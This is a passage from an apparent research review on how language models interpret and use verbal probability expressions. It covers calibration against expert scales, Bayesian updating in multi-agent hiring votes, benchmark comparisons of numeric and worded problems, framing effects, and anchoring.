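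An error of 4.5 points is harmless near the middle of the probability scale but can be serious near the ends. If one agent believes something at 95% and the next reads its message as 90.5%, the odds drop from 19 to about 9.5, so expressing the probability in words has halved the evidence ratio.

People are fairly consistent when they translate probability words into numbers and numbers into words. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz tested both directions in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* and got very similar results. But a model can convert a number to a word and back without error and still use words that others might misunderstand, for example if it calls 30% "likely" and reads "likely" as 30%.

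In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) compared models' choice of probability words with expert scales, which assign each description a range of probabilities. They gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for an event and had each model pick one of seven descriptions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same description for the same data, and the true value was on average 8 points from the middle of that description's range. For the weaker models, most of which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, the average distance was 24 to 41 points.

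The weaker models tended to choose descriptions that were too strong, which is the opposite of what the upward shift in reading would predict. A model that reads "likely" as a higher probability than people do should use the word only for higher probabilities, and so should understate. The most likely explanation is that small models don't use the same scale to turn words into numbers and numbers into words, as their round-trip errors also suggest. For such models, a table of how they read probability words is a poor guide to how they use them.

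The models in this experiment also had to describe how precise the estimates were, on a scale from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". All nine, including GPT-5.4, mostly used moderate phrases regardless of the data. An agent may therefore tell other agents quite accurately that something is likely but give them little idea of how strongly the evidence supports that estimate.

### When the model has its own opinion

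In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models to interpret 14 expressions of uncertainty, each describing another person's belief. In a typical item, Sonia believes it is unlikely to rain today, and the question is how probable she thinks rain is. When the statements concerned private matters that no reader could check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models agreed with the most common human answers better than individual people typically did.

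They then used statements of general knowledge, half of them true and half false. The question was still about the speaker's belief, so whether the statement was true should have made no difference, and it had little effect on people's answers. The six best models, however, assigned the same word a probability 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible". Nine of the ten models again showed a gap, of 6 to 17 points, on 400 further statements.

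This habit would count the prior twice in an update. Suppose an agent gives a candidate a 20% chance of being qualified. A colleague who started from even odds and has since seen one private signal writes that the candidate is "likely" to be qualified, meaning 75%. Going from even odds to 3 to 1 takes a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3. The agent's odds of 1 to 4 should therefore become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

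If the agent's doubts lower its reading of "likely" by 7 points, to 68%, it infers a likelihood ratio of 2.1 instead of 3 and ends at 35%. The agent then uses the 20% twice, first as its starting point and again in its reading of the message. In Grether's formula, this would look like a weight of about 1.25 on the prior, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect.

Belem and colleagues tested GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Petridis and colleagues deliberately left speakers and statements out of their prompts, so their results don't show whether newer models still let their own view of a statement affect the number they assign to a probability word. This question matters most for groups of agents, where each agent has already formed its own view when it reads the others' verdicts.

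### Setting, language and subject

People also read the same word differently in different settings, sometimes sensibly, since a "likely" earthquake and a "likely" rain shower needn't have the same probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* covered six settings, including floods, cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations. The setting changed how well most models chose their words, though it hardly affected GPT-5.4. The changes followed no regular pattern, and high stakes had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4's consistency is useful to an experimenter who moves from a hiring story to a medical one, although a person would probably vary more.

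In medicine, the official meaning of a probability word can be far from its ordinary one. On drug labels, the European Commission defines a "rare" side effect as one that occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 people and a "common" one as one that occurs in at most 1 in 10 (Vanderbilt Health, *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic*, 2026). People take "rare" to mean about 10%, according to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of earlier studies. Vanderbilt researchers put 800 patient-style questions to four commercial models, whose average figures went as high as 4% for "rare" and 36% for "common", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms*. Both figures are above the regulator's limits, though the one for "rare" is closer to the limit than the public's 10%. In some conditions the models declined to give a number more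 than 90% of the time, and anxious wording made them more reluctant.

In Tang and colleagues' tests, switching the prompt from English to Chinese made a modest difference for most expressions but a large one for "we doubt", whose median moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. A common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which reverses the sense, so the translation may explain the shift. The median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both models. Whether the prompt was about a man or a woman made almost no difference.

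A model's choice of words also depends on its audience. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) tested six commercial models on trivia questions in various social roles. When the prompt described an exchange between a citizen and a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty. An agent that reports to a superior may therefore hedge out of politeness, in which case a reader who converts every hedge into a probability will underestimate the agent's confidence.

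### Relative phrases

Many descriptions compare one probability with another. In the recruiter's prompt, one likelihood was "distinctly lower" than the other, and an agent might report that a candidate now looks "much less likely" to be qualified. In *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, Elsaesser and Henrion (1989) asked how large a difference such phrases express. They wanted expert systems, an early kind of AI program, to explain Bayesian updates in plain English.

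Nineteen technical staff at a research company saw pairs of probabilities, such as a revision from 5% to 1%, and picked the phrase that best described each change. Across 747 pairs, the phrases matched fixed differences in probability better than fixed ratios of probabilities or odds. People called an increase "a little more likely" up to about 9 percentage points, "somewhat more likely" up to about 18, "quite a bit more likely" up to about 32, and "a great deal more likely" beyond that. Cutoffs of this kind reproduced 72% of the choices. Decreases followed much the same pattern, except that the cutoff for "a great deal less likely" depended on the starting probability.

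A phrase that stands for a fixed change in percentage points is awkward for a Bayesian, because evidence multiplies odds. Suppose an agent reports that a signal made a candidate "quite a bit more likely" to be qualified, and that the phrase means 25 points. If the agent went from 50% to 75%, the likelihood ratio was 3. If it went from 10% to 35%, the ratio was 4.8, and from 70% to 95% it was 8.1. A second agent would need to know the first agent's starting probability to work out the strength of the signal from the phrase.

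The same problem arises when a relative phrase describes a likelihood. If "distinctly lower" means 20 points lower, the recruiter's two likelihoods could be 90% and 70%, or 75% and 55%. From an even prior, a good impression leads to nearly the same posterior in both cases (56% and 58%), but a bad impression leads to 25% in the first and 36% in the second.

Elsaesser and Henrion gave people numbers and asked for phrases, so their result might not hold exactly when people turn phrases into numbers. They also studied only people. Petridis and colleagues suggest comparative phrases as a topic for later work, noting that "more likely" could describe a move from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%.

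### What a misreading does to the posterior

Suppose a prompt says only that it is "possible" that a candidate is qualified, and the recruiter then sees a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who takes "possible" to mean 37% and applies Bayes' rule correctly starts from odds of 0.59 and ends at 2.35, or 70%. With the models' average reading of 51%, the same correct update starts from odds of 1.04 and ends at 4.16, or 81%.

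| Reading of "possible" | After a signal with ratio 4 | After a signal with ratio 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, an everyday low reading | 50% | 6% |
| 37%, the human average that Petridis and colleagues use | 70% | 13% |
| 46%, the average in Duan and colleagues | 77% | 18% |
| 51%, the average of the 19 models | 81% | 21% |

The models' reading of the prior and the 37% reading differ by a factor of 1.77 in odds, whatever the signal is. Misreading the prior by that much has the same effect as receiving an extra piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.77. The recruiter's good impression in the biased version has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, so the choice of reading can matter more than the signal. It can also change the decision. If a bad hire loses three times what a good one gains, the threshold for hiring is 75%, and the model hires a candidate whom someone using the 37% reading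 turns down.

Disagreement between people has an even larger effect. Kent's colleagues read "serious possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%. After a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4, their probabilities would range from 50% to 94%.

Misreading the two likelihoods changes the posterior less when both errors go in the same direction. If a model reads the recruiter's 80% and 60% as 85% and 65%, the posterior stays at 57% after a good impression and is 30% instead of 33% after a bad one. Petridis and colleagues found roughly this shift for "likely" and "unlikely".

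The posterior is much more sensitive to the numbers assigned to words for small probabilities. In the other prompt from the hiring experiment, a qualified candidate would "almost certainly" make a good impression, while a good impression from an unqualified one would be "a rare occurrence". With Kent's 93% for the first phrase and the public's 10% for the second, the likelihood ratio is 9.3 and the posterior is 90%, almost exactly what the DeepSeek-R1 agent answered. If "rare" means 4%, the posterior is 96%, and on the European Commission's definition it is at least 99.9%.

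## The same problem in words and in numbers

A researcher can test whether wording matters by giving agents the same problem twice, once with the probabilities in numbers and once in words. Han and colleagues made this comparison in the votes that the recruiter's example comes from, though their paper is mainly about voting rules.

### The hiring vote

Each vote had 40 agents, all running on GPT-4o or all on DeepSeek-R1. Thirty-two agents had prompts that gave them the aim of hiring the candidate only if qualified. Five others always favoured hiring, and three always opposed it. For each vote, a program randomly chose whether the candidate was qualified, at even odds, and then drew a good or bad impression for each agent. Hiring required a majority of at least 21 votes. The group was right if it hired a qualified candidate or rejected an unqualified one.

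In a one-round vote, each agent read its prompt and voted. In a two-round vote, the agents voted, learned how many of the 40 had said yes, and voted again. Only the second vote counted. Han and colleagues used the same candidates and impressions for both voting rules, with new agents for each. They ran 50 votes for every combination of model, signal, wording and rule. The table shows how often the groups were right.

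| Model and rule | Unbiased signal, numbers | Unbiased signal, words | Biased signal, numbers | Biased signal, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one round | 100% | 100% | 56% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two rounds | 100% | 100% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, one round | 100% | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, two rounds | 100% | 100% | 48% | 50% |

The wording made a difference of more than 4 percentage points in only one case. With the biased signal and two rounds, R1's groups were right in 88% of votes with numbers and 78% with words.

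### Why one round can't expose a bad guess

With the unbiased signal, an agent only has to vote yes after a good impression and no after a bad one. If all 32 agents do this, the group is right more than 99.9% of the time, so the agents could have reached their perfect scores without any calculation.

With only one round, the biased signal is no better as a test of how agents read the words. Under sincere voting, an agent votes for the state it finds more probable. If the prior is even, it needs to know only which state makes its signal more likely, and that is clear from the worded prompt. An agent that reads the two phrases as 99% and 51% therefore votes the same way as one that reads them as 80% and 60%.

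Nor does correct updating produce good group decisions here. If the candidate is qualified, about 26 of the 32 impressions are good, and the group almost always hires. If the candidate is unqualified, about 19 are still good, and with the five automatic yes votes that makes 24. The group turns the candidate down only if there are 15 or fewer good impressions, which has a probability of 9.2%. Counting a tie as a rejection, a group of perfect sincere updaters is right this often:

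½ × 99.997% + ½ × 9.2% = 54.6%

The one-round scores of 50% to 56% are what such a group would get, but they are also what a much worse group would get by hiring everyone, since that would be right half the time. Since both kinds of group hire nearly every candidate, small differences between the scores mostly reflect how many of the 50 candidates happened to be qualified.

A more calculating agent might notice that its vote matters only when the other 39 agents split 20 to 19 in favour. If the other 31 vote on their impressions, this split means that 15 of them had good impressions and 16 had bad ones. That is much more likely when the candidate is unqualified, so even an agent with a good impression should put the odds at about 650 to 1 against the candidate being qualified, and vote no. But if every agent reasons this way, the group rejects every candidate. Han and colleagues prove that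 when a large group shares one aim and the signal is biased like this, no single rule is stable if all voters follow it without randomising.

A group can do better in one round if its members vote by different rules. If ten of the 32 agents always vote no and the other 22 follow their impressions, the group is right 85% of the time. However, an agent can't tell from the prompt whether it should be one of the ten.

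### What the second round reveals

The first-round tally solves this problem because it shows how many agents had a good impression, assuming that they voted accordingly. Five of the yes votes are automatic, and the rest come from good impressions. Each good impression multiplies the odds that the candidate is qualified by 4/3, and each bad one halves them. With g good impressions among 32, the odds are

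(4/3)^g × (1/2)^(32 − g)

These odds reach 1 when g is 22.6, so the break-even tally is 27.6 yes votes. At 28 votes, the probability that the candidate is qualified is 59%, and at 27 it is 35%. An agent should therefore vote yes in the second round if at least 28 agents did so in the first, whatever its own impression, because the tally already includes it. A group that does this is right 91.0% of the time when the candidate is qualified and 88.4% when the candidate is not, or 89.7% overall.

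R1's groups were right in 44 of 50 votes with numbers, where ideal play would average 44.9. GPT-4o's groups did no better with two rounds than with one, as if most agents had repeated their first vote. We therefore can't tell from GPT-4o's results whether words are harder to use than numbers, because it made little use of the tally in either version.

The sizes of the two likelihoods matter in the second round. Suppose the agents read the worded prompt as 90% and 60% instead of 80% and 60%. After one good impression, this raises the posterior only from 57% to 60%. After a tally of 28 yes votes, it lowers the posterior from 59% to 4%, because each bad impression now divides the odds by four instead of two, and the tally contains nine of them. The break-even tally rises to 29.8, and the group is right 83.7% of the time.

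The table gives the same calculation for other readings, assuming that all 32 agents share the reading while the true likelihoods are 80% and 60%.

| Reading of the two phrases | Posterior after one good impression | Break-even tally | Group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 55% | 56% | 25.1 | 83% |
| 75% and 65% | 54% | 27.5 | 90% |
| 80% and 60% | 57% | 27.6 | 90% |
| 85% and 65% | 57% | 29.3 | 84% |
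| 90% and 60% | 60% | 29.8 | 84% |
| 95% and 60% | 61% | 31.2 | 68% |

The misreading in the fourth row, which is roughly the upward shift that Petridis and colleagues found, lowers the group's score by 6 percentage points, although it makes no difference after one good impression. The second row is also a misreading, but it doesn't lower the score, because agents with that reading would still vote yes from 28 votes upwards. A good group score is therefore weak evidence that the agents read the words correctly.

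It isn't proof of Bayesian updating either. Before the first round, an agent that knows the likelihoods should expect 27.4 yes votes, the average of the totals for the two kinds of candidate. Han and colleagues describe a "surprisingly popular" strategy, in which agents vote yes in the second round if the first-round tally exceeds this number. Here, both that strategy and Bayes' rule lead an agent to vote yes if the tally is 28 or more and no otherwise.

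The worded prompt also left out the sizes of the two fixed groups, calling each a small minority where the numerical version gave about 12% and 7% of voters. This omission alone does little damage. An agent that ignored the fixed voters and treated all 40 votes as impressions would put the break-even tally at 28.3, and a group of such agents would be right 88% of the time. If those agents also read the phrases as 90% and 60%, they would be right 76% of the time, close to R1's 78%. Other combinations of errors would fit R1's result just as well.

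### Forty-four correct votes and thirty-nine

The rates of 88% and 78% represent 44 and 39 correct votes out of 50. If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 29% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Reliably detecting a true difference of 10 points would take more than 200 votes with each wording. Fewer would be enough if both wordings were tested on the same candidates and impressions, as the two voting rules were.

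The worded groups probably fell short of ideal play, though. A group that is right 89.7% of the time would get 39 or fewer out of 50 right only about 1% of the time, while a group that reads the phrases as 90% and 60% would do so 18% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with R1's agents guessing somewhat wrong numbers and then updating well, but we can't conclude from it that they did worse than R1's agents who were given the exact numbers.

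The comparison also changed more than the presence of numbers. In the numerical prompt, a qualified candidate would "likely" make a good impression, with "about 80% chance" added in brackets, so the test compared words and numbers together with words alone. The chatbot had also rewritten the descriptions instead of just deleting the figures. If R1 really did worse on the worded prompts, the new phrasing could explain some of the loss.

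### Numbers in the agents' explanations

Han and colleagues asked every agent to explain its vote briefly. They report that almost every agent updated by Bayes' rule, and that many agents with worded prompts guessed a concrete value for each description and then updated on the guesses. These explanations are more direct evidence than the votes of how the agents used the words. A Bayesian may also use one value per description, instead of a range, when there is only a single signal. But one value is not enough in the second round, where the agents had to combine 32 impressions described by the same two phrases.

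Models may guess numbers partly because of how they usually write about probability. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) examined models' written reasoning on Bayesian problems and found a clear preference for percentages and Bayes' theorem. The models tended not to use counts of cases, such as 400 of 700 candidates, even when the prompts asked for them. A model that reasons this way needs a number to start with, so it has to make one up if the prompt doesn't give one.

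Han and colleagues refer to "many" agents but don't give a count. A count would have been informative, because their 16 combinations of model, signal, wording and rule involved 32,000 agents, half of them with worded prompts. A record of the values the agents guessed would also have helped to distinguish misreading from bad updating.

The appendix gives two complete examples of an agent's answers. The first is from an agent that saw the biased figures in numbers, had a bad impression and put the probability at 33.3%. It also predicted about 26.3 yes votes in total, which is right if the 32 agents follow their impressions. The expected share of yes votes among them is then two thirds (a third of 80% plus two thirds of 60%), and adding the five automatic votes gives 26.3. The agent voted no although it expected the group to hire. It didn't consider what a nearly even split would reveal about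 the candidate, which is the step that distinguishes strategic from sincere voting.

The second is the agent that reached a probability of 91% from a worded prompt. The example is labeled as having a biased signal, but the prompt called a good impression of an unqualified candidate "a rare occurrence", which would be an odd way to describe a likelihood of 60%. The first-round tally suggests that the label is wrong. Only 14 agents voted yes, which implies nine good impressions if the agents voted according to their impressions. If the likelihood for an unqualified candidate were 60%, the average tally would be about 24, and a tally of 14 or lower would occur about three times in 10,000. If it were 20%, the average would be about 11, and a tally of 14 would be unremarkable.

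If the example does belong to the unbiased signal, the appendix contains no answer from an agent that was given the biased signal in words. A poor guess could have changed R1's results only for those agents.

In the second round, this agent wrote that it would expect 8 to 12 yes votes for an unqualified candidate and 28 to 32 for a qualified one. It correctly concluded that 14 votes pointed to an unqualified candidate and switched its vote to no. The agent clearly put numbers on the words, but it never wrote down the two likelihoods behind its 91% or its expected tallies. Even a complete explanation can therefore omit the numbers an agent guessed.

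### Longer problems with one right answer

Votes don't show how strongly an agent believes something, so it would be better to compare the probabilities agents give when asked. *QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) did this with models that are now old. Its problems use Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked unknowns where the probabilities for one depend on the values of others. In a network about car insurance, for example, the unknowns include the owner's attitude to risk and the severity of an accident. Each question gives the model some observations and asks for the probability of one further fact. The test set has 230 questions and ten networks, with an average of 27 statements per network.

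Each statement has a numerical and a verbal version. For example, the numerical version gives the share of car owners with a "psychopathic" attitude to risk as 2%, and the verbal version gives "almost no chance" of that attitude. Schrader and colleagues replaced each number with the closest expression in the University of Illinois survey. When several expressions were equally close, they picked one at random, so 10% could become "improbable", "little chance" or "chances are slight". In a tenth of cases they used the second-closest expression, to imitate the way speakers differ. They scored the answers to both versions against the exact answer calculated from the original numbers.

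The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest general model in the test. The last column is the root mean square error, which measures the typical distance from the right probability and gives large misses extra weight. An error of 0.326 is about 33 percentage points.

| Answer or prompt | Exactly right | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.9% | 0.363 |
| Question and observations, no probabilities | 3.1% | 0.361 |
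| Numbers, answered directly | 36.7% | 0.304 |
| Numbers, step by step | 37.1% | 0.326 |
| Words, answered directly | 5.7% | 0.391 |
| Words, step by step | 8.7% | 0.341 |

With step-by-step reasoning, replacing numbers with words cut the share of exact answers from 37.1% to 8.7%, but raised the typical error only from 0.326 to 0.341. The share of exact answers is a poor basis for comparing words with numbers, because an answer counts as exact only if it is within one part in 10,000 of the right one. For the recruiter's good impression, the correct posterior is 4/7, so 57.14% would pass and 57% would fail. Someone who reads only "likely" and "less likely" can't be that precise except by luck, or in the few cases where the words settle the answer. Most of the drop is therefore due to information that the words don't contain. Schrader and colleagues therefore focus on the typical error when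 they discuss the worded problems.

The typical error is a fairer measure, but its small increase doesn't mean that GPT-4 Turbo handled words almost as well as numbers, because the model had little accuracy to lose. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.363. Measured by squared error, the model's step-by-step answers improved on that by 19% with numbers and 12% with words. When it had to answer directly, the gap between the two versions was much larger, and its answers to the worded problems were worse than always answering 50%. Even a perfect reader of the worded problems would make some error, because the scoring uses numbers that the reader can't see. QUITE gives no estimate of how large that unavoidable error is.

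The two scores also show that GPT-4 Turbo erred differently with numbers than with words. If the exact answers contribute no error, its other step-by-step answers must have missed by about 41 points with numbers and 36 with words. With numbers, it tended either to complete the calculation or to go badly wrong. Schrader and colleagues found that arithmetic and rounding mistakes were common, and that models sometimes gave up because the problem was too complex. With words, GPT-4 Turbo was seldom exactly right, but its misses were a little smaller.

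Newer models would probably do much better on the numerical problems, since Filbry and colleagues found that models with a reasoning mode can calculate simple posteriors almost perfectly. Repeating QUITE with such models would be more informative, because if a model makes no arithmetic mistakes, any error on the worded problems would come from the wording.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

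An agent system can also split the task, so that the model interprets the words and ordinary software does the updating. Schrader and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral to translate each statement into ProbLog, a programming language for probabilities. With numbers, this system got 54.5% of questions exactly right and had a typical error of 0.244, far better than GPT-4 Turbo. With words, about two thirds of its programs failed to run, and each failure counted as an answer of 50%. Its typical error was then 0.319, still lower than GPT-4 Turbo's.

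*LEAP* (2026) divides up forecasting in a similar way. One call to a model produces the prior without any evidence. Other calls are each given a single piece of evidence and describe in words how strongly it supports each possible outcome. Fixed rules turn these labels into likelihoods, and a program combines them by Bayes' rule. The model is never given the running total, so the forecast so far can't affect how it rates the next piece of evidence. The fixed rules also keep each label's value consistent, but if a value is wrong, it will be wrong in every forecast.

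In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model translates a statement of belief into a prior distribution, which records both where the belief is centred and how firm it is. A person who has no information about a coin gets a prior that treats every bias as equally likely. When the speaker was "quite confident" in a belief, the model produced a prior centred on 50%, equivalent to having already seen four heads in eight flips. After eight heads in ten new flips, the most probable bias is 80% with the first prior and 67% with the second.

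A formula does the updating in these examples, so that step is certain to be correct. The interpretation of the words is less certain. Eight flips is not much evidence for a belief held with confidence, and someone who had watched the coin for an afternoon might use the same words. The system's mistakes therefore come mainly from misreading the words, and a user can inspect the resulting number and correct it.

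### When only the wording changes

Rewording a voting problem can greatly change how models vote, even when no information is lost. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a problem in which each voter's interest conflicted with the group's. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. They didn't have to update on a private signal, but the result suggests that some differences between the two prompts in the hiring experiment may come from the chatbot's rewording rather than the missing numbers.

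Stating the same probability in two ways can also change a model's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) used pairs such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding" in high-stakes questions. According to a summary of the results in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), the recommendation changed category in about a third of the matched sets across seven models. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and direct reversals were less common. Any such change is an inconsistency because both wordings give the same probability, whereas a different answer can be reasonable when "likely" replaces "80%".

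Reasoning models seem less affected by this kind of change. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 models on choices between risky prospects. Describing outcomes as gains or losses affected the conversational models' choices but not those of the reasoning models, in the settings tested. This makes it somewhat more likely that any real loss in R1's votes when probabilities were given in words came from the missing numbers rather than the new prompt's style. The evidence is indirect, since a prompt about a gamble is much simpler than one about a vote among 40 agents.

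Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tested the effect of rewording evidence in problems with exact posteriors. He took the probabilities that two small OpenAI models assigned to a set of possible replies, rather than asking the models for a number, and fitted a formula that converts these probabilities into a posterior. The results were largely stable when he paraphrased the evidence and changed appropriately when he changed its content, although the order of the evidence also affected them. The paraphrase test, which used only 24 scenarios, suggests that rewording evidence need not change a posterior much if the information stays the same.

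No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given current reasoning models the same Bayesian problems in numbers and in words and scored their stated posteriors. The closest experiment, in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used lotteries. Seven models first chose between pairs of lotteries with numerical probabilities. The researchers then measured how each model read 14 expressions, such as "likely", by offering it a choice between a prize with a known probability and the same prize with a chance described only by the expression. They took the model's reading to be the known probability at which it chose each option half the time. Finally, they put expressions with suitable readings into the original lotteries.

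This design removes the main ambiguity in the hiring votes and in QUITE, because the words should stand for nearly the same probabilities as the numbers they replace. The models' choices still changed when words replaced numbers. Wang and colleagues described the choices with prospect theory, a psychological theory of decisions under risk. Most models' general attitude to risk stayed fairly stable, but the weight they gave to losses and how they distorted probabilities changed more. The larger models were steadier, though not constant, and the shifts followed no interpretable pattern.

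However, the number a model would use in Bayes' rule may differ from the measured reading. A model might treat "likely" as 80% but avoid unknown odds, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn. It might then be indifferent between "likely" and a known 70%, and the method would record 70%. Prospect theory also fitted two of the seven models poorly even with exact numbers, so changes in their fitted weights are hard to interpret.

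Wang and colleagues also prevented the models from calculating, because they wanted quick, intuitive choices like those in the original experiments with people. They turned reasoning off in the open models, and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to work out expected values. The R1 agents in the hiring votes, by contrast, were free to turn the words into numbers and calculate with them.

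## Whether models hold on to the numbers they guess

An agent that reads "rarely" as 10% and uses that figure once makes no mistake if 10% is the mean of the values the word could stand for. Many agents in the hiring vote guessed values in this way. But the guess stays in the agent's text, and the agent may keep using it when later cases contradict it, which is a failure to revise. The agent may also anchor, meaning that it moves its estimate toward a number that carries no information. That number could be an irrelevant figure in the prompt, an arbitrary opening price in a market, or the agent's own earlier guess, which adds nothing to the word it came from.

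### A correct revision

Suppose qualified candidates make a good impression 80% of the time, and the agent reads in its prompt that unqualified ones "rarely" do. It takes this to mean about 10%. It then reads the records of ten unqualified past candidates, four of whom had made a good impression. If the true rate were 10%, four or more in ten would occur only 1.3% of the time, so the agent should suspect that the writer meant a higher rate.

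The size of the revision depends on how firmly the agent held its first reading. Statisticians often express this with a beta distribution, a prior over rates that works like a number of cases already seen. A prior worth 20 cases, two of them good impressions, has a mean of 10% and puts 90% of its probability between about 2% and 23%, which is a reasonable spread for "rarely". Adding the ten records gives

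(2 + 4) / (20 + 10) = 20%

The table shows the result for other priors with the same mean. The last column is the probability that a new candidate is qualified after a good impression, starting from even odds.

| What the agent's 10% is worth | Revised rate | Posterior for a new candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it uses only the records) | 40% | 67% |
| 10 cases | 25% | 76% |
| 20 cases | 20% | 80% |
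| 40 cases | 16% | 83% |
| It never revises | 10% | 89% |

The agent that keeps 10% applies Bayes' rule correctly to the new candidate, and its working would appear to contain no mistakes, but it arrives at odds of 8 to 1, twice those of the agent that revised to 20%.

### How firmly models hold a rate

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this firmness directly in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They told models a coin's rate of heads, attributing it to a source with a stated track record, then showed them 16 new tosses. They used the size of the revision to work out how many tosses the stated rate counted for.

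The weight depended heavily on the question. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Llama 3.1 8B didn't revise the stated rate at all. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, it revised as if the stated rate were worth 54 tosses of evidence. An ideal Bayesian would use the same rate to answer both questions. The other five models in this test, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, did revise when asked the first question, with weights from 11 to 288. In the recruiter's case, a weight of 11 would move the agent's estimate from 10% to 24%, and a weight of 288 only to 11%.

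When the old evidence came as counts, reasoning before answering helped models weight it much more accurately. Without reasoning, models gave 64 earlier tosses the weight of anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses, depending on the model, the question and whether the prompt listed the tosses or only gave totals. Three open models reasoned first, writing down the old counts and adding the new ones, and they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the tosses only 55% to 73% as much weight when the prompt gave totals as when it listed them.

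However, a probability word comes with no count of cases. To combine "rarely" with "four in ten", a reasoning model must first decide how many cases its interpretation of "rarely" should count as, and careful arithmetic doesn't determine that number.

The closest experiment to the recruiter's problem is in Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. A model has to judge whether chips come from a mostly red or a mostly blue urn. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The prompt omits that figure and gives at most a short description of the participant, so the model has to guess a reliability and put it into Bayes' rule. If the urns are 80% one colour, a report has a likelihood ratio of 2.1 when reliability is 80%, and 1 when it is 50%.

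A guess of 50% therefore gives the report no weight, and the models often made that guess for reasons unrelated to the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, made that guess for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white.

In a longer version, the same participant made twelve reports. When the program told Luna, at low effort, after each round whether the report had been true, Luna's average guess rose from 51% to 76%. A Bayesian who started by treating every reliability as equally likely would have risen almost exactly as much, from 50% to 75%, after eleven reports of which 80% were true. When the program scored the guesses but never revealed whether the reports were true, Luna stayed at 50% throughout, which isn't clearly an error because unchecked reports are weak evidence of their own reliability.

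So a current model can revise a guessed likelihood well. But Arnold and colleagues asked the model for the reliability again in every round. An agent that settles on 10% for "rarely" in its reasoning may never be prompted to reconsider.

In less structured tasks, models sometimes update too little and sometimes too much. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that forecasts usually moved in the right direction but not far enough, compared with the combined forecast of human forecasters. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found that models overreacted.

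### Anchoring in people

In the best-known demonstration, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so it would not have affected a perfect reasoner's estimate.

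The anchoring index is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors, here 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

A guess for "rarely" differs from the wheel's number because the agent comes up with it itself. People also start from numbers of their own. Someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka, for example, may start from 0°C, the figure for water, and work downwards. In Epley and Gilovich's *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants described adjusting from numbers they had generated but not from numbers the experimenter had supplied. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) found that these adjustments tend to be too small, and *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) proposed that people stop once they reach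 a plausible value. If anything from 15% to 25% seems plausible after the recruiter's ten records, someone starting from 10% would stop at 15%, and someone starting from the observed 40% would stop at 25%.

Later work has weakened this account. Simmons and colleagues (2010) concluded that people also adjust from supplied numbers, but are often unsure which way to adjust, which hides the effect. They no longer regard the distinction between the two kinds of anchor as fundamental. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction. FORRT's record of replications of *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists one failure and one mixed result. Forewarning people made no reliable difference, although anchoring itself was robust. There is therefore much better evidence that starting numbers influence estimates than there is for this explanation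 of why they do.

### Anchoring in models

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of the test. In one, the model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, then estimated it. In the other, an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about the weight of a pelican. They asked each question 100 times in each condition. The table shows the average index for the first version and the share of questions with a clear effect in each version.

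| Model | Index, related anchor | Clear effect, related anchor | Clear effect, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

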